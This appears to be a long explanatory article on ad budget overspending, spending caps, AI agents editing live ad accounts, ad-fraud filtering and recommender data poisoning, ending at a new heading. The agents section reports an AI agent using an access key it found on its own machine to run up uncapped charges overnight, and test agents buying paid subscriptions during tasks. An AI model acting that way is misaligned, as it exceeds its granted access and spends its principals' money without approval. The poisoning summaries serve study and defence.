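DoorDash charges for an ad only when the customer places an order, which can happen long after the click. In the first week of June 2024, its large corporate campaigns overspent their goals by nearly 25%. Part of the cause was a standard feature called fast finish, which dropped all pacing at a fixed time in the evening and spent the rest of the budget as fast as possible to avoid leaving money unspent. This produced a burst of clicks just before a campaign reached its goal, and many of the resulting orders came in afterwards.

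Garg, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Fast Finish*, describe the replacement. Campaigns that have overspent in the past now start their fast finish later, at a time t that the system calculates as a fraction of the day:

t = earliest start + (latest start − earliest start) × √[(R − R_min) ÷ (R_max − R_min)]

R is the campaign's past spending divided by its goal. With the paper's example settings, fast finish starts between 85% and 95% of the way through the day, and only differences in R between 1.03 and 1.50 affect the start time. A campaign that usually overspends by 10% would start at about 9:20 p.m. instead of 8:24 p.m. Without the square root, it would start at about 8:45 p.m., so the square root makes the system react strongly even to moderate overspending. Throttling also now ends gradually. If the system was keeping a campaign out of 60% of auctions, that share falls by one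 percentage point a minute over an hour.

When a later start reduces overspending, the rule can use the lower figure to set an earlier start, and overspending returns. DoorDash therefore allows the start to move only later, and recalculates it from scratch at longer intervals. Garg and colleagues list a better solution as an open problem.

In a one-week live test, the team split each campaign's budget in two and ran one part under the old system and the other under the new, so neither system could spend the other's share.

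| Campaigns | Overdelivery, old system | Overdelivery, new system | Extra time live per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.0% | 4.7% | 45 minutes |
| Largest 28 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 48 minutes |

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that statistically significant results are hard to get with so few campaigns. They also report no figures for underspending, the problem that fast finish was meant to solve. A week is too short to show whether fewer campaigns run out of money at the end of the month. The reduction in overdelivery is plausible because the mechanism is direct, but about two thirds of the overdelivery remained. Predicting in-flight orders, as Pinterest does with clicks, might reduce it further.

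### What a daily budget allows

On most large platforms a daily budget is an average, and the system may exceed it on a busy day if it spends less on others. The limits come from Google's *About spending limits*, from Jon Loomer's *Increased Budget Flexibility* for Meta, and from OpenAI for the ads in ChatGPT. For a daily budget of $100 they are:

| Platform | Most it can spend in one day | Most over a longer period |
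|---|---|---|
| Google, most campaigns | $200 | $3,040 a month |
| Meta | $175 | $700 a week |
| ChatGPT Ads | $200 | $700 in seven days |

Meta's daily allowance used to be 25% over the budget, and that was still the rule in April 2023.

### Meta's failure of 23 April 2023

Early that Sunday, Meta's system began paying far too much for ads on its customers' behalf. AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* dates the overspending to roughly 2 to 8 a.m. Eastern time. Meta's status page, quoted in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023), listed the start as 1 a.m. Pacific (4 a.m. Eastern). Meta temporarily shut down the Audience Network, which places its ads in other companies' apps, and marked the problem as resolved at 7:40 p.m. Eastern, according to MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend*. Most of the money went on Facebook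 and the Audience Network, with less on Instagram.

AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta's Overspending Glitch* describes an advertiser that usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday and had a daily budget cap of $50,000. During the glitch, the account had spent $60,000 by 9 a.m. without producing any sales or website traffic. A woman who sells homemade clothes and normally spent $50 to $150 lost $12,500 against a cap of $10,000. Both accounts stayed within the 125% of the cap that Meta's rules allowed, although early complaints described campaigns that spent more than double their caps. AdExchanger put the total at tens of millions of dollars and possibly hundreds of millions, but Meta published no figure.

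The system had mostly raised the price of ads rather than their number. Of 3,000 advertisers who used the analytics firm Varos, about 36% paid at least twice the normal price per thousand views. Meta's sales representatives told four advertisers that the fault came at least partly from web-to-app optimization, a product Meta had been urging advertisers to switch on. AdExchanger also suspected the bidding software, because nearly worthless views were selling at huge prices. The two explanations are compatible, since a fault that inflates many advertisers' bids at once also raises the prices they all pay.

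Sources disagree about cost caps, the limits advertisers set on what they will pay per conversion. AdExchanger reports that the caps stopped working, which let campaigns spend up to their daily budgets. MediaPost reports that companies with cost caps were not affected. Both could be partly right if the caps failed only where web-to-app optimization was on, but nobody has published the data to test this. Some of the coverage also confusingly uses "cost cap" to mean the daily budget. AdExchanger's version is more detailed, with figures from individual accounts, and it explains how an account with a $50,000 limit could normally spend so little.

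Refunds were slow and uneven. Meta said publicly that day only that it had resolved "a technical issue", and on 2 May it added that some accounts would get compensation. Six agency executives expected to recover half to two thirds of the day's spending, probably as ad credits, according to AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error*. Advertisers had to discover the fault themselves and submit weeks of records showing their normal spending. Meta turned down the clothes seller's first request, and she borrowed money to cover the gap. The first refunds arrived on 12 May, in amounts with no clear pattern, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*, citing Bloomberg.

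Meta never explained what went wrong in the bidding, whether cost caps had failed, or how it calculated the refunds. It also didn't say why no automatic check stopped the spending in the first hour, or whether a new release caused the fault. If a release did cause it, a rollback might have ended it sooner.

A similar failure occurred less than a year later, on 14 February 2024, when Meta's automated shopping campaigns spent about 75% of the daily budgets of two clients of a Philadelphia agency in under a couple of hours. The price per thousand views was around $250 instead of less than $28. The agency's co-founder describes repeated overspending over the following weeks, again despite cost caps, in The Verge's *Meta's 'set it and forget it' AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024). Meta issued a refund almost a month after the incident, without an explanation. It told The Verge that it had fixed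 "a few technical issues" and that the system was working for the vast majority of advertisers.

### Protections that fail together

Adding a cost cap to a budget cap gives an advertiser extra protection only if the two can fail separately. If each fails on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on one day in a million. If the same fault disables both, they fail together on one day in a thousand, as often as a single cap would.

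In April 2023 the budget caps did stop spending at 125% of the set budget. But advertisers had set their budgets at 10 or 20 times what they expected to spend, so as not to miss an exceptionally good day, and relied on the cost cap to limit spending on ordinary days. Once the cost cap failed, the budget cap allowed a loss of 20 times a normal day's spending. The budget cap's software was independent of the cost cap, but advertisers had chosen the budget on the assumption that the cost cap would work.

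A cost cap also depends on the same data as the bids. In one method from the *Practical Guide*, the highest bid allowed per conversion is

bid limit = remaining budget ÷ conversions still needed

A campaign with a $1,000 budget and a cost cap of $20 per conversion needs 50 conversions. Suppose it has spent $600 and received 20. The remaining $400 has to buy 30 more, so the limit per conversion falls to $13.33. If a fault counts every conversion twice, the system records 40 conversions and seems to need only ten more, so the limit rises to $40 even though the campaign is actually paying $30 per conversion. A predicted conversion rate that is ten times too high does even more damage, because it makes the bid for each view ten times too high while the limit stays the same.

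A useful third protection is an anomaly stop that ignores conversions and predictions. It compares spending in the past hour with the same hour in earlier weeks and, if spending is unusually high, pauses the campaign through a separate switch. The account that lost $60,000 normally spent about $100 an hour. If the money went out evenly over six hours, a limit of $1,000 in any one hour would have triggered the stop after six minutes. With a five-minute delay in the records, the loss would have been about $1,800.

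Such a stop would also interrupt a real rush of customers. The platform could let conversions override it, but then a fault in the conversion data would disable the stop. The advertiser's own order records are a better test of whether the rush is real, because the platform's software doesn't produce them.

### What an advertiser can do alone

The simplest protection is to set the daily budget low enough that the business could bear the loss even if the platform exceeded the budget by the full permitted margin. An advertiser who can afford to lose $1,000 in a day can set a budget of at most $571 on Meta or $500 on Google. This may stop ads early on an unusually good day, but the advertiser can raise the budget when that happens.

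Meta also offers a spending limit for the whole account, and all ads stop when the account reaches it. Thread Transfer (2025), a marketing guide, recommends that new advertisers set it at 1.5 times their monthly budget. For an account that spends $2,500 a day, that is about $112,500, which is high enough to allow the whole $60,000 loss. Raising the limit by $20,000 each week would have capped the loss at $20,000. But someone has to remember to raise it, and the guide lists accounts where ads stopped for days before anyone noticed.

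An advertiser can also run a script that compares spending with the shop's own orders every few minutes and pauses the campaigns if the two diverge. The script should also send an alert when it can't read the figures, since a platform outage could otherwise stop it from working without the advertiser noticing. It can also catch hostile clicks that drain a budget. It is safer to try new optimization products on one small campaign first, because many of the businesses hit in 2023 had accepted Meta's suggestion without a trial. Regularly exporting and saving spending and sales data also helps, because Meta asked for weeks of evidence before paying refunds.

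### AI agents with access to live accounts

In 2026 several ad platforms began letting AI agents change campaigns in advertisers' accounts. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI assistant find and use another company's tools. *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026) reports that by November Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X all ran official MCP servers.

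Meta's tools let an agent build and edit whole campaigns. According to Meta's *Ad creation and management*, anything new starts out paused, and the assistant asks the user for confirmation before activating it. This protects against unwanted new campaigns but does less for campaigns already running, because a separate tool edits those. Jon Loomer's *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude* lists budgets among the things that tool can change. The agent also gets access to every account the user can reach, which at an agency may include all its clients' accounts.

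The confirmation depends on the assistant, not on Meta's ad system. *Introducing Ads CLI* (Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta's command-line tool as suitable for AI agents. This tool also creates campaigns in a paused state, but Meta built it to run unattended, it has options that suppress every prompt, and one short command activates a campaign. Units are another risk. The tool counts in cents, so the command for a $50 daily budget contains the number 5000. An agent that did the same in a tool that counts in dollars would set a budget of $5,000.

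X gives agents 23 tools, ten of which can change an advertiser's account. New campaigns always start paused, and Rijo (2026), in *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*, describes activating them as a deliberate human step. However, one of the ten tools activates campaigns, so a person makes that decision only if the assistant's software asks them first. Advertisers who only want reports can withhold write permission, which blocks any changes to the account.

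Google has been more cautious. Its server could only read data until 2 November 2026, when a new version added tools for creating ad assets, uploading videos and managing labels. The agent must do a dry run before committing each change, and it still can't change budgets, bids or campaigns. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* that the new tools are on by default and that Google's guide still described the server as read-only a week later. A company that approved the server because it was read-only may now have one that can make changes. Published accounts of Amazon's server conflict. Rijo describes a read-only launch, while Digital Applied (2026) lists access to campaigns and billing.

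The platforms' ordinary spending limits still apply to an agent's campaigns, but they are multiples of a budget that the agent may be able to edit. On ChatGPT Ads, the daily maximum is twice the highest budget active at any point that day. If an agent enters $10,000 instead of $100 and corrects it a minute later, the campaign may still spend up to $20,000 before midnight. Some third-party tools add their own caps. One example is Supermetrics, whose assistant can change campaigns on seven platforms (Rijo, 2026, *Supermetrics AI campaign tool gains ChatGPT Ads, its 7th ad platform*).

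Telling the agent to stay within budget is no substitute for such a cap, as Brinsa (2026) argues in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*. An agent that misreads a number will misread it again when it checks its own work. The limit has to be set somewhere the agent can't change it. Meta's account spending limit is a good candidate, since none of the campaign tools on Meta's list can edit it. Human approval works best for the few actions that can lose a lot of money quickly, such as activating a campaign or raising a budget by more than a set percentage.

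There are still no documented cases of agents overspending ad budgets, perhaps because their access is new and agencies have little reason to publicize such mistakes. In the closest published case, an agent at the marketing-data company Improvado ran up $1,768 in one night, apparently on a paid service rather than ads. It had found a working access key in a file on its own machine. The key had no spending cap, and 161 scripts shared it. Improvado had relied only on the agent's instructions to prevent this.

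## Filtering out fake traffic

A campaign can stay within its budget and still spend much of it on views and clicks that don't come from customers. Bots are programs that visit web pages automatically. Pacing software counts their clicks like any others, and so does the model that trains on the log.

### Who gains from fake traffic

Publishers, who own the websites and apps that show ads, gain most directly from fake traffic because they earn money for each view or click. At $5 per thousand views, a million bot views earn $5,000. DoubleVerify (2025), a company that sells fraud detection, describes a network of white-noise apps that each took at least $225,000 a month from unprotected advertisers.

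An advertiser gains by exhausting a rival's budget with fake clicks. Suppose two plumbers advertise in the same town and a click costs $20. Fifty fake clicks use up one plumber's $1,000 daily budget, and the other is then the only one advertising in the search results. In a second-price auction, the remaining plumber also pays less per click, because the rival's bid no longer sets the price.

False clicks do further damage if they reach the training data. If the rival normally gets 20 customers from 1,000 clicks and the attacker adds 250 clicks, the measured conversion rate falls from 2% to 1.6%, and automated bidding lowers the rival's bids by a fifth. Refunding the clicks doesn't correct this, so the platform also has to remove them from the data.

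App developers can claim credit for installs they didn't cause. Many advertisers pay for each new installation of their app, and the money often goes to whoever showed the last ad the user clicked before installing. An app that reports clicks its users never made collects the payment whenever one of them happens to install the advertised app. Ad networks, which supply ads to apps and count the clicks, can also inflate the count in their own software.

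Some fake traffic involves no fraud. Search engines and web archives send bots to pages, and the pages load ads for these bots as they do for human visitors.

### General and sophisticated invalid traffic

The industry's usual definitions come from the Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020). The council is a US association of media companies, advertisers and agencies that accredits measurement services. It avoids the word "fraud", which implies intent, and divides invalid traffic by how hard it is to find:

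| Category | How to find it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General | Lists and other routine checks | Known crawlers, data centres known for bots, unknown browsers, ads measuring 0 × 0 pixels |
| Sophisticated | Advanced analysis, several kinds of evidence, human investigation | Bots posing as people, hijacked phones, people paid to click, ads hidden behind other ads, falsified conversions |

The Media Rating Council requires accredited companies to remove general invalid traffic, but only encourages them to look for sophisticated invalid traffic. The sophisticated category includes people's own activity to "harm others", such as clicks meant to drain a competitor's budget. A technique can move to the general category once the industry has a reliable list or rule for it. In *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), the council considers it very likely that a material amount of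 sophisticated invalid traffic goes undetected.

Privacy protections make detection harder because they hide network addresses and browser details. *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024), the latest amendment to the standard, requires companies to report traffic as unknown when they can't judge it, rather than assume it is valid or invalid. Suppose a filter has enough information to judge 700,000 of a million views and finds 35,000 of those invalid, a rate of 5%. Counting the other 300,000 as valid would lower the rate to 3.5% and give fraudsters a good reason to hide these details too.

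### Before the bid, after serving and at billing

A filter can act at three points:

| Stage | Main signals | What it achieves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bid | Network address, browser and device identifiers, name of the site or app | The advertiser doesn't buy the view | The request omits or falsifies the information |
| After serving | Browser behaviour, visibility of the ad, timing and pattern of clicks | The view doesn't count | The bot imitates a person well |
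| At billing | Earlier verdicts, late discoveries, what happened after the click | The advertiser doesn't pay, or gets a credit | The invoice uses a different count |

A filter that runs before the bid has only milliseconds to check a request and depends on what the request contains. The standard format for bid requests recommends including the network address and browser description but doesn't require them. The filter compares whatever it receives with lists from earlier detections, so it misses new bots.

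Blocking fake traffic shows fraudsters which of their methods are detected. For this reason, the Media Rating Council requires filtering after the ad is served and advises caution about blocking beforehand. One compromise is to serve the ad but not count the view.

After an ad is served, code that runs with it can observe the browser directly, and the analysis can take hours or days. But the ad has already used its slot, and the view may already be in the training data. Google's *Filtering invalid traffic to ensure quality* describes filtering both before and after serving, and adds that Google gives visitors no sign that it has flagged them.

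Billing can take later events into account. For app installs, Ivie and colleagues require companies to match each install to a view and a click that they measured directly. An install is suspicious if it follows the click implausibly quickly or if nobody opens the app afterwards.

Each stage can work while another fails. A list may correctly identify a bot's address, but the buying platform may bid without checking it. If the later filter catches the view and the invoice reflects this, the advertiser doesn't pay for it. An invoice can match the filtered count exactly and still include every bot view that both filters missed.

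### What a good filter still gets wrong

Suppose 100,000 of a million ad views are fake. A filter that catches 90% of the fake views and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones will flag 90,000 fake views and 18,000 real ones, so a sixth of the 108,000 flagged views are real. Of the 892,000 views that pass, 10,000 are fake, or about 1.1%. At $5 per thousand views, advertisers still pay $50 for fake views, and publishers lose the $90 they should have earned from real ones.

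The same filter does much worse on cleaner traffic. If only 1% of the views are fake, it flags 9,000 fakes and 19,800 real views, so more than two thirds of its alarms are wrong. It also reports an invalid rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true one. If the two error rates are known, a simple formula corrects the figure:

true share of fakes = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

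In the first example, this gives (10.8% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 10%. The catch rate is hard to establish. A company can measure it by sending its own bots through the filter, but the result holds only for similar bots.

Industry-wide fraud rates should be read with care, especially as many come from companies that sell fraud detection. Fraudlogix's *The State Of Ad Fraud 2026* puts invalid traffic at 20.64% of 105.7 billion ad views and estimates that roughly $37 billion of US ad spending is at risk. DoubleVerify reports that declared bots and known data centres account for well below 1% of views bought through automated auctions. The two rates measure different things, since DoubleVerify's excludes sophisticated invalid traffic, and they come from different customers and filters.

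The $37 billion figure seems to come from applying the 20.64% rate in Fraudlogix's sample to most US digital advertising, since dividing the figure by that rate gives about $180 billion. It is not an estimate of what advertisers lost, and would equal their losses only if the sample were typical, fake views cost as much as real ones, and no platform filtered or refunded any of them. Academic researchers who don't sell filters have measured some kinds of invalid traffic. Of the two studies described below, one covers a single ad format in China and the other covers seven AI agents on a test site, and neither estimates a rate for the whole industry.

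### The Adalytics dispute

In March 2025 Adalytics, a company that analyses advertising data for brands, published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, which presents evidence that ads regularly reach bots that are easy to recognize. It uses more than a petabyte of browsing records from three bots, covering over seven years and two million websites. None of the bots is run to earn ad money. HTTP Archive, which archives web pages, declares itself as a bot and has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013. URLScan.io, which checks pages for security threats, doesn't declare itself. Adalytics doesn't name the company that runs the third bot.

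Thousands of brands, including the US Navy and the government's health-insurance site, had their ads served to these bots over at least five years. Many of the ads contained code that referred to bot-avoidance services from DoubleVerify or its competitor Integral Ad Science (IAS). An IAS tool for publishers labelled 17% of visits by declared bots as human, and 77% of visits by undeclared ones. Some pages showed ads to visitors that the tool had correctly identified as bots.

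DoubleVerify replied that advertisers aren't billed for every ad served, because it removes general invalid traffic from the counts used for payment. It also objected that over 90% of the published examples involve URLScan, which isn't a declared bot. Of the 115 examples, 62 showed no sign that DoubleVerify had measured the ad. DoubleVerify says it correctly detected every "eligible" view, meaning those for which it still had full data.

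These objections don't affect the 17% figure, which covers only declared bots. But the figure comes from one IAS product that the Media Rating Council had not accredited, so it is poor evidence about DoubleVerify or about the counts IAS gives advertisers after filtering.

The evidence on billing is weaker. Adalytics suspected, based on log files and invoices from some of its clients, that those clients had paid for ads served to declared bots. The Media Rating Council defended the accredited companies' methods, but it hadn't tested each example and doesn't see the billing. Settling the question would require matching individual bot views with the invoices and any later credits.

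This kind of bot may cost advertisers little. DoubleVerify estimates that less than 0.3% of views involve general invalid traffic that its filters can't stop before the bid. On a $10 million campaign, that would be less than $30,000, even if the advertiser received no credit for those views. But the estimate includes only the bots that DoubleVerify recognizes.

In AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?*, people in the industry suggested several reasons why bots that openly identify themselves got through. The selling platform may not pass on the browser description that identifies the bot. A former IAS employee claimed that the company had run its detection on only half of the traffic. Platforms may also hesitate to block traffic from data centres because people who use a VPN, a service that hides their IP address, appear to browse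 from one.

Outdated IP address tables are another possible explanation. A bot in an Australian data centre received a Hershey's ad aimed at Delaware, and its IP address had last belonged to a US location almost three years earlier. A bot-detection expert told AdExchanger that sampling and VPNs couldn't explain why the same well-known bot got through for years, and called the problem a detection failure.

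Whether an ad was billed or only served matters less for costs that a refund doesn't cover. The head of one ad agency pointed out that refunding the verification company's fee doesn't return the money spent on the ads and data. Even a full credit comes too late to reach the people the campaign missed that day.

### Ad networks that count accidents as clicks

Most filters assume that the software counting clicks can be trusted. In *When Ad Networks Misbehave*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found Chinese apps in which it couldn't be. They studied splash ads, which fill the screen when an app opens. Some of these ads open the advertiser's page when the user shakes the phone. An ad network supplies the app developer with the software that shows the ad, determines what counts as a shake and reports it for billing.

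If the motion threshold for opening an ad is too low, walking or picking up the phone is enough to open it, and the advertiser pays for a click that nobody intended. In one Wi-Fi app with a reported 520 million monthly users, these ads opened even when the phone lay still on a table. The ad network could change the threshold remotely.

Ad software that opens ads without the user's intent often stops when it detects a test environment. Wu and colleagues therefore built simulated phones with contacts, installed apps and realistic movement. Of 100 apps already known to open ads this way, 96 did so again on these phones, but only 18 did without these signs of ordinary use.

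The team then tested 31,823 apps from four Chinese app stores, opening each one every five minutes for 24 hours. The simulated movements stayed below the level that a Chinese standard treats as a deliberate shake. Depending on the store, 1.70% to 4.96% of the apps opened ads without a deliberate action. The true share could be higher, because some networks may activate the behaviour only at certain times or for certain campaigns. In all 100 randomly sampled cases, the responsible code was in the ad network's software, not the developer's own.

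One large advertiser worked with the researchers after noticing inconsistencies in its conversion figures. Two ad networks admitted the practice, and one of them repaid 4 million yuan (about $600,000), or 18% of what the advertiser had paid it during the period. The repayment shows that at least one advertiser was paying for false clicks, which the Adalytics study couldn't establish. The 18% is probably not typical, since suspicious figures prompted this advertiser to investigate. The researchers studied only splash ads on Android phones in China.

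Ordinary filters are badly suited to this fraud because the person, the phone and the app are all real. The best evidence would be the phone's motion readings at the moment of the "click", but ad networks usually don't keep them. Advertisers can instead look at what people do after the click. If one network's visitors leave the page within a second far more often than another's, many of them probably never meant to open it.

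### How fake conversions mislead automated bidding

Bots can fill in forms and install apps, so paying per conversion protects advertisers only partly against fake clicks. Advertisers sometimes rely on it because a bot that clicks and leaves earns nothing. When a bot does convert, automated bidding counts its visit as a success.

Suppose an insurer sets a target of $20 for each request for a quote, and its ads run on two websites:

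| | Honest site | Fraudulent site |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real requests | 20 | 2 |
| Fake requests | 0 | 48 |
| Measured conversion rate | 2% | 5% |
| Bid per click | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Bid justified by real requests | $0.40 | $0.04 |

If the insurer pays what it bids, it spends $1,400 on 70 recorded requests. That is $20 each, so the campaign appears to be on target. But only 22 of the requests are real, so each real request costs about $64.

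The higher bid also wins more of the fraudulent site's traffic, and the site can easily supply more bots. If the site sells 3,000 clicks the following week at the same rates, the insurer spends $3,400 on 170 recorded requests, still at $20 each, but each real request now costs $131. The model may also learn what the bots have in common, such as a type of phone or a time of day, and raise its bids for similar traffic on other sites. With a fixed budget, any extra spending on bots reduces spending on the honest site.

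A filter can break this loop only if the traffic it flags is excluded from the training data as well as from the advertiser's bill. The Media Rating Council requires companies, where they can, to stop crediting conversions to views that they have identified as sophisticated invalid traffic. This is hard to do in time because identifying such traffic can take days, and some ad systems update their models within seconds. A platform can withhold conversions from new or suspicious sources until it has checked them, but the model then learns more slowly about legitimate new sites. Google's data exclusions are a poor remedy here because they remove all conversions from a given period, including legitimate ones.

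Advertisers can make fraud more expensive by optimizing for an event that is hard to fake, such as a paid order or a conversation between a customer and the sales staff. This leaves less data. If one request in ten leads to a sale, the random error in the measured rate becomes about three times as large, which can be too much for a small campaign. A simpler check is to compare sales per recorded request across websites. In the example, the insurer's staff would find that almost none of the requests from one site lead to a sale.

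### AI agents that browse for real customers

AI browsing agents visit websites on a person's behalf to compare products, fill in forms or buy things. Their visits are automated but may reflect a real customer's interest.

Websites can recognize current agents fairly easily if they can watch them for long enough. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded seven agents and 56 students as they booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum on a test website. The agents included ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The study trained one classifier on browser properties, such as screen size and fonts, and another on typing, scrolling and mouse movements. It scored each with F1, which combines the share of its identifications that are correct with the share of cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

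The classifier using browser properties scored 0.82, and the one using behaviour scored 0.999. People move the mouse continuously and type unevenly, whereas the agents' pointers jumped straight to the click location. Some agents pasted whole texts or pressed keys a few milliseconds apart.

The classifier had to name the right agent, and with browser properties it mostly confused agents with one another. These errors lowered its scores but matter little to an advertiser who only wants to know whether a person is present. However, the students used their own computers, which made them easier to tell from the agents than people might be in practice.

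When Wang and colleagues tested the behaviour classifier on a task it hadn't trained on, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Combining both kinds of data kept the score at 0.93 or above. The combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach full accuracy, so it can help after an ad is served but is far too slow to use before the bid. Future agents may also imitate people better.

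Existing tools did much worse. Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The other six completed their tasks.

AI agents respond to ads differently from people. *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) reports 300 trials of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a copy of an Austrian news site. When the task was to subscribe, the agents ignored image-only banners and clicked clearly labelled buttons. Another task was to find and enter a sweepstake that required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude bought the subscription in every trial, and Gemini in 70%. The agents had been given fictitious card details, so the results show that they would make a purchase but are not evidence that anyone wanted the subscription. These models have since been replaced, and newer agents may behave differently.

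Even harmless agents can distort a click model. If a fifth of an image banner's views come from agents that never click, the advertiser's bids for human views fall by 20% unless the model can distinguish agents from people.

Whether an agent's visit should count as invalid depends on what the advertiser is paying for. A brand that pays for people to see its ad shouldn't pay for a view by software. A purchase that a customer asked an agent to make is a real sale, and removing it from the data would train the bidding software to avoid a paying customer. Clicks are harder to classify, because an agent may click an ad to meet a customer's request or because it was the first suitable button on the page. It therefore makes sense to report agents as a separate group, with a separate price for their views and clicks, and to judge their conversions by whether the customer pays and keeps the product.

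According to Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*, IAS and DoubleVerify counted agents' visits as general invalid traffic and did not report them separately. After IAS reported a rise in invalid traffic at the news site Salon, one advertiser stopped all its spending there, including on ads for human readers. The ad management company Raptive looked for such traffic but did not find enough to worry about.

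The industry hasn't yet agreed on a rule for visits by agents acting for a person, which the Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists as a grey area. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the council plans to publish the first part of its draft AI standards for comment in early 2027 and the second by mid-2027. According to PPC Land's *IAB Australia forces every crawler into one of four verdicts*, the industry association IAB Australia advises publishers to restrict live agents on ad-funded pages and advises brands to admit them to product pages.

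All of these rules would be easier to apply if agents identified themselves. *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are* (Rijo, 2026) describes a proposed US law that would require this of AI bots that collect website content. A similar requirement for shopping agents would let advertisers separate agents that comply from human visitors, but bots built for fraud would still pose as people.

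## Resisting fake users and poisoned behaviour data

In data poisoning, someone plants false behaviour, usually through fake accounts, so that the recommender learns from it and changes what it shows to real people. The attacker might be a seller with an unpopular product, or a group that wants a misleading video to spread. Bots that earn money per view or click are different because they don't need the recommender to learn from them.

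### How fake accounts change what others see

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of other people. A simple version recommends items that share buyers with something the person already owns. Suppose a shop has six real customers, and then two fake ones join:

| Customer | Kettle | Teapot | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | | |
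| Ben | ✓ | | |
| Cleo | ✓ | | |
| Dan | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Eva | | ✓ | |
| Finn | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Fake 1 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Fake 2 | ✓ | | ✓ |

A common measure of how closely two items are related is

similarity = customers who bought both ÷ √(buyers of the first × buyers of the second)

The fake customers lower the kettle's similarity to the teapot from 0.29 to 0.24 and raise its similarity to the lamp from 0 to 0.47. Ana, Ben and Cleo now see the lamp first, although no real customer has bought it with a kettle.

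Obscure items are easy to link in this way because few honest purchases dilute the fake ones. Suppose that in a larger shop 10,000 people own the kettle and 400 own the teapot, including 100 who own both. The similarity between the kettle and the teapot is then 0.05. If the lamp has only ten real buyers, 40 fake customers who buy it with the kettle bring its similarity to the kettle to 0.056, which is higher than the teapot's similarity based on 100 real customers.

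Newer recommenders compare embeddings, the numbers learned for each user and item, instead of counting how often two items are bought together. But embeddings are learned from the same purchase records, and items with many buyers in common end up with similar embeddings, so a false link between items can affect these recommenders too.

### Aims, knowledge and number of accounts

An attacker may want to promote an item, demote a rival's, or make recommendations worse for everybody. *Spattack* (2025) describes attacks that target specific items as stealthier and more harmful in practice than general sabotage. Results in *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) support the point about stealth. When the researchers added fake users equal to 1% of the real ones to three public datasets, recommendation accuracy stayed at 96% to 99.7% of its normal level. A platform that monitored only overall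 accuracy would probably have missed the attack.

Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Some assume full access to the model and its data, which is a demanding test for a defence but rarely realistic. Others hide the model, so the attacker has to design fake accounts using a substitute model and hope they also work on the real one. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) sets three conditions for a practical attack: it needs little knowledge of the system, it works on unfamiliar models, and its fake accounts are hard to tell from real ones.

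Researchers usually cap the number of fake accounts at a share of the real user base, often 1%, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. They commonly limit each fake account to about as much activity as an average real user.

For promotion, the usual measure of success is the hit rate:

hit rate = real users who see the target in their top 20 ÷ real users tested

The rate at which people see an item after an attack needs to be compared with the rate before it, since some people would have seen the item anyway. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that some users take more fake accounts to reach than others.

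### IndirectAD promotes one item through another

The kettle in the example serves as a bridge to the lamp. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack based on this idea. The attack looks for a bridge item that is easy to promote to the intended audience, then uses the fake accounts to promote that item and to link it to the target item.

The team tested the attack offline on Amazon purchases of books and art supplies, games on Steam, and film ratings from MovieLens. Each dataset had between 6,000 and 32,000 users. The attack used data from half of the users, and the team then trained three types of recommender on the full data plus the fake accounts. The number of fake accounts was only 0.05% or 0.1% of the number of users in the attacker's half, or between one and 15 accounts.

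In the main test on books, ten fake accounts put the target book in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of a group of users with similar tastes. The book reached none of them without an attack or with an earlier attack method. But the rates in this test are all multiples of about 1 in 1,050, so 1.14% is only 12 people. With five fake accounts, the book reached four people.

Other results in the paper make the advantage look smaller. In a test on randomly chosen book buyers, the earlier attack reached 0.31% and IndirectAD 0.74%. On MovieLens, a single fake account appeared to raise the hit rate by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, but the paper's two sets of results without any attack differ by up to 0.6 points, so this gain could easily be due to chance.

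The attack's fake accounts were also easier to distinguish from real users than it first appears from the detection results. An existing detector achieved an AUC of at most 0.22, where 0.5 is guessing, because it usually rated the fake accounts as less suspicious than real ones. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of at least 0.78, though a platform would have to know to reverse it.

A simple check of which items occur together reached an AUC of 0.72. When only 30% of the fake accounts contained both the bridge and the target, the AUC fell to 0.61, but the hit rate also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%. Even an AUC of 0.72 is of little use for finding ten accounts among thousands, because nearly all the alarms would be false.

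### Sharpness-Aware Poisoning aims at unfamiliar models

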